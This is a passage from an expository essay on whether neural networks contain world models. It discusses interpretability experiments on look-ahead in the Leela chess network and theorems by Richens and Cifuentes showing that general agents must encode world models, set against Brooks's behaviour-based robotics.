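- **Copied activations.** The team ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the original run. At layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88. That is enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.
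- **A single attention weight.** One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.
- **A probe.** A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe could read the seventh move only weakly, though better than from a random network, so it seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Leela also represents more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares that one winning line depended on, the network often switched to another. How far and how strongly it looked ahead varied greatly with the type of position.

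These results concern good moves in a few likely lines. A full predictive model would give the board that follows from any legal move, including a bad one, and nobody has shown that Leela has such a model. The opponent's replies had little direct effect in the copying experiments, although probes could recover some information about them. The evidence therefore supports selective look-ahead, which is more than a representation of the current board.

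Leela is a harder case for Brooks than Othello-GPT, because no sensor can detect a move that nobody has made. But it is a weaker example of a model that nobody designed, because Leela was trained to imitate a search and Othello-GPT was not. Leela learns from games in which a search program explores possible continuations, and its training target is how often the search visited each move. Looking ahead is part of what the network learns to imitate, although its designers did not specify how it should do so.

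Look-ahead does not always determine what Leela plays, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the network's top move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanisms worked normally in these puzzles, but the later layers tended to shift the output toward safe moves, and 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

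This loosely resembles Brooks's robots, where a new layer can replace the output of an older one that already produces complete behaviour. Leela's layers can also play chess on their own, at ratings that rise from 609 after the first layer to 2,268 for the whole network. Such a system can have an internal model of the future and still act on a general preference instead.

### What a general agent has to know

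Richens and colleagues proved mathematically that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world works. They define a world by its states, its actions, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A world model is any estimate of these probabilities with a bounded error, which is the predictive sense of the term.

The theorem assumes that:

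- the agent sees the complete state of the world
- there are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change
- the agent does not choose its actions at random
- for goals with up to n steps, including choices between alternative goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Someone who observes only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then calculate each probability P with an error of at most

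√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if P is 0.5, n is 101 and the agent does at least half as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1. The estimate improves if the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 70% of the time. The agent can aim either for the door to open at most r times in ten pushes or for it to open more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so the best agent chooses that. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it switches. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer, without watching the door, that the probability of a push opening it is between about 65% and 74%.

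Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They present this as an answer to Brooks, whom they interpret as claiming that all intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations of the world.

The defence that worked for Othello-GPT does not work against the theorem. The theorem's agent can see everything, which is the ideal case for Brooks, and it still needs to know what its actions will do. But the theorem does not specify what form that knowledge takes. Richens and colleagues state that it establishes a model in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) but does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. Information scattered across hundreds of reflexes would satisfy the theorem, so it does not require the kind of model Brooks rejected, a central one that a general program can manipulate.

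The dispute may then be partly about what "model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy can count as containing an implicit model of the world. By that standard, Herbert had a model of its office, because its rules for turning at doors reflected the layout.

The proof also requires an unusual kind of competence. Its goals amount to questions about probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent that handles them well has the answers. But the agent does not have to be good at every goal. In an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

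The theorem does not explain why Othello-GPT represents the board. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. Othello-GPT's training similarly rewards only predictions of the next move. The network has no goals, and the theorem requires that earlier states can be reached again, which is impossible in an Othello game. The theorem and the game experiments are therefore separate evidence, the first about predicting the effects of actions and the second about tracking a state.

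Brooks's robots had imperfect sensors and never saw the complete state of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents with limited senses and to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. For agents that do not act at random, Cifuentes also narrowed the required goals to choices between two sequences of steps.

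The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can reach one without noticing. Its best strategy is to choose the more likely goal at the first step and then move at random until it gets there. This works only because the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes expects that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

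If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, the agent no longer needs a model of the underlying world. It is an open question which probabilities an observer could still recover in that case. This case also fits Brooks's robots best. Herbert, for example, closed its hand when any object, can or not, broke the beam between its fingers.
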